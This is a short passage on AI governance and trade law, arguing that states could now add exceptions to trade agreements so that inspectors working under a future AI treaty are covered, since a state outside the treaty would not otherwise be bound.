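None of this would bind State D if it stayed outside the AI treaty. State A would need State D's consent to change the trade agreement, for example by extending its exception for regulators to cover inspectors working under an AI treaty. Governments could include this extension in the trade agreements they are negotiating now, while no AI treaty exists and they would give up little by agreeing to it.
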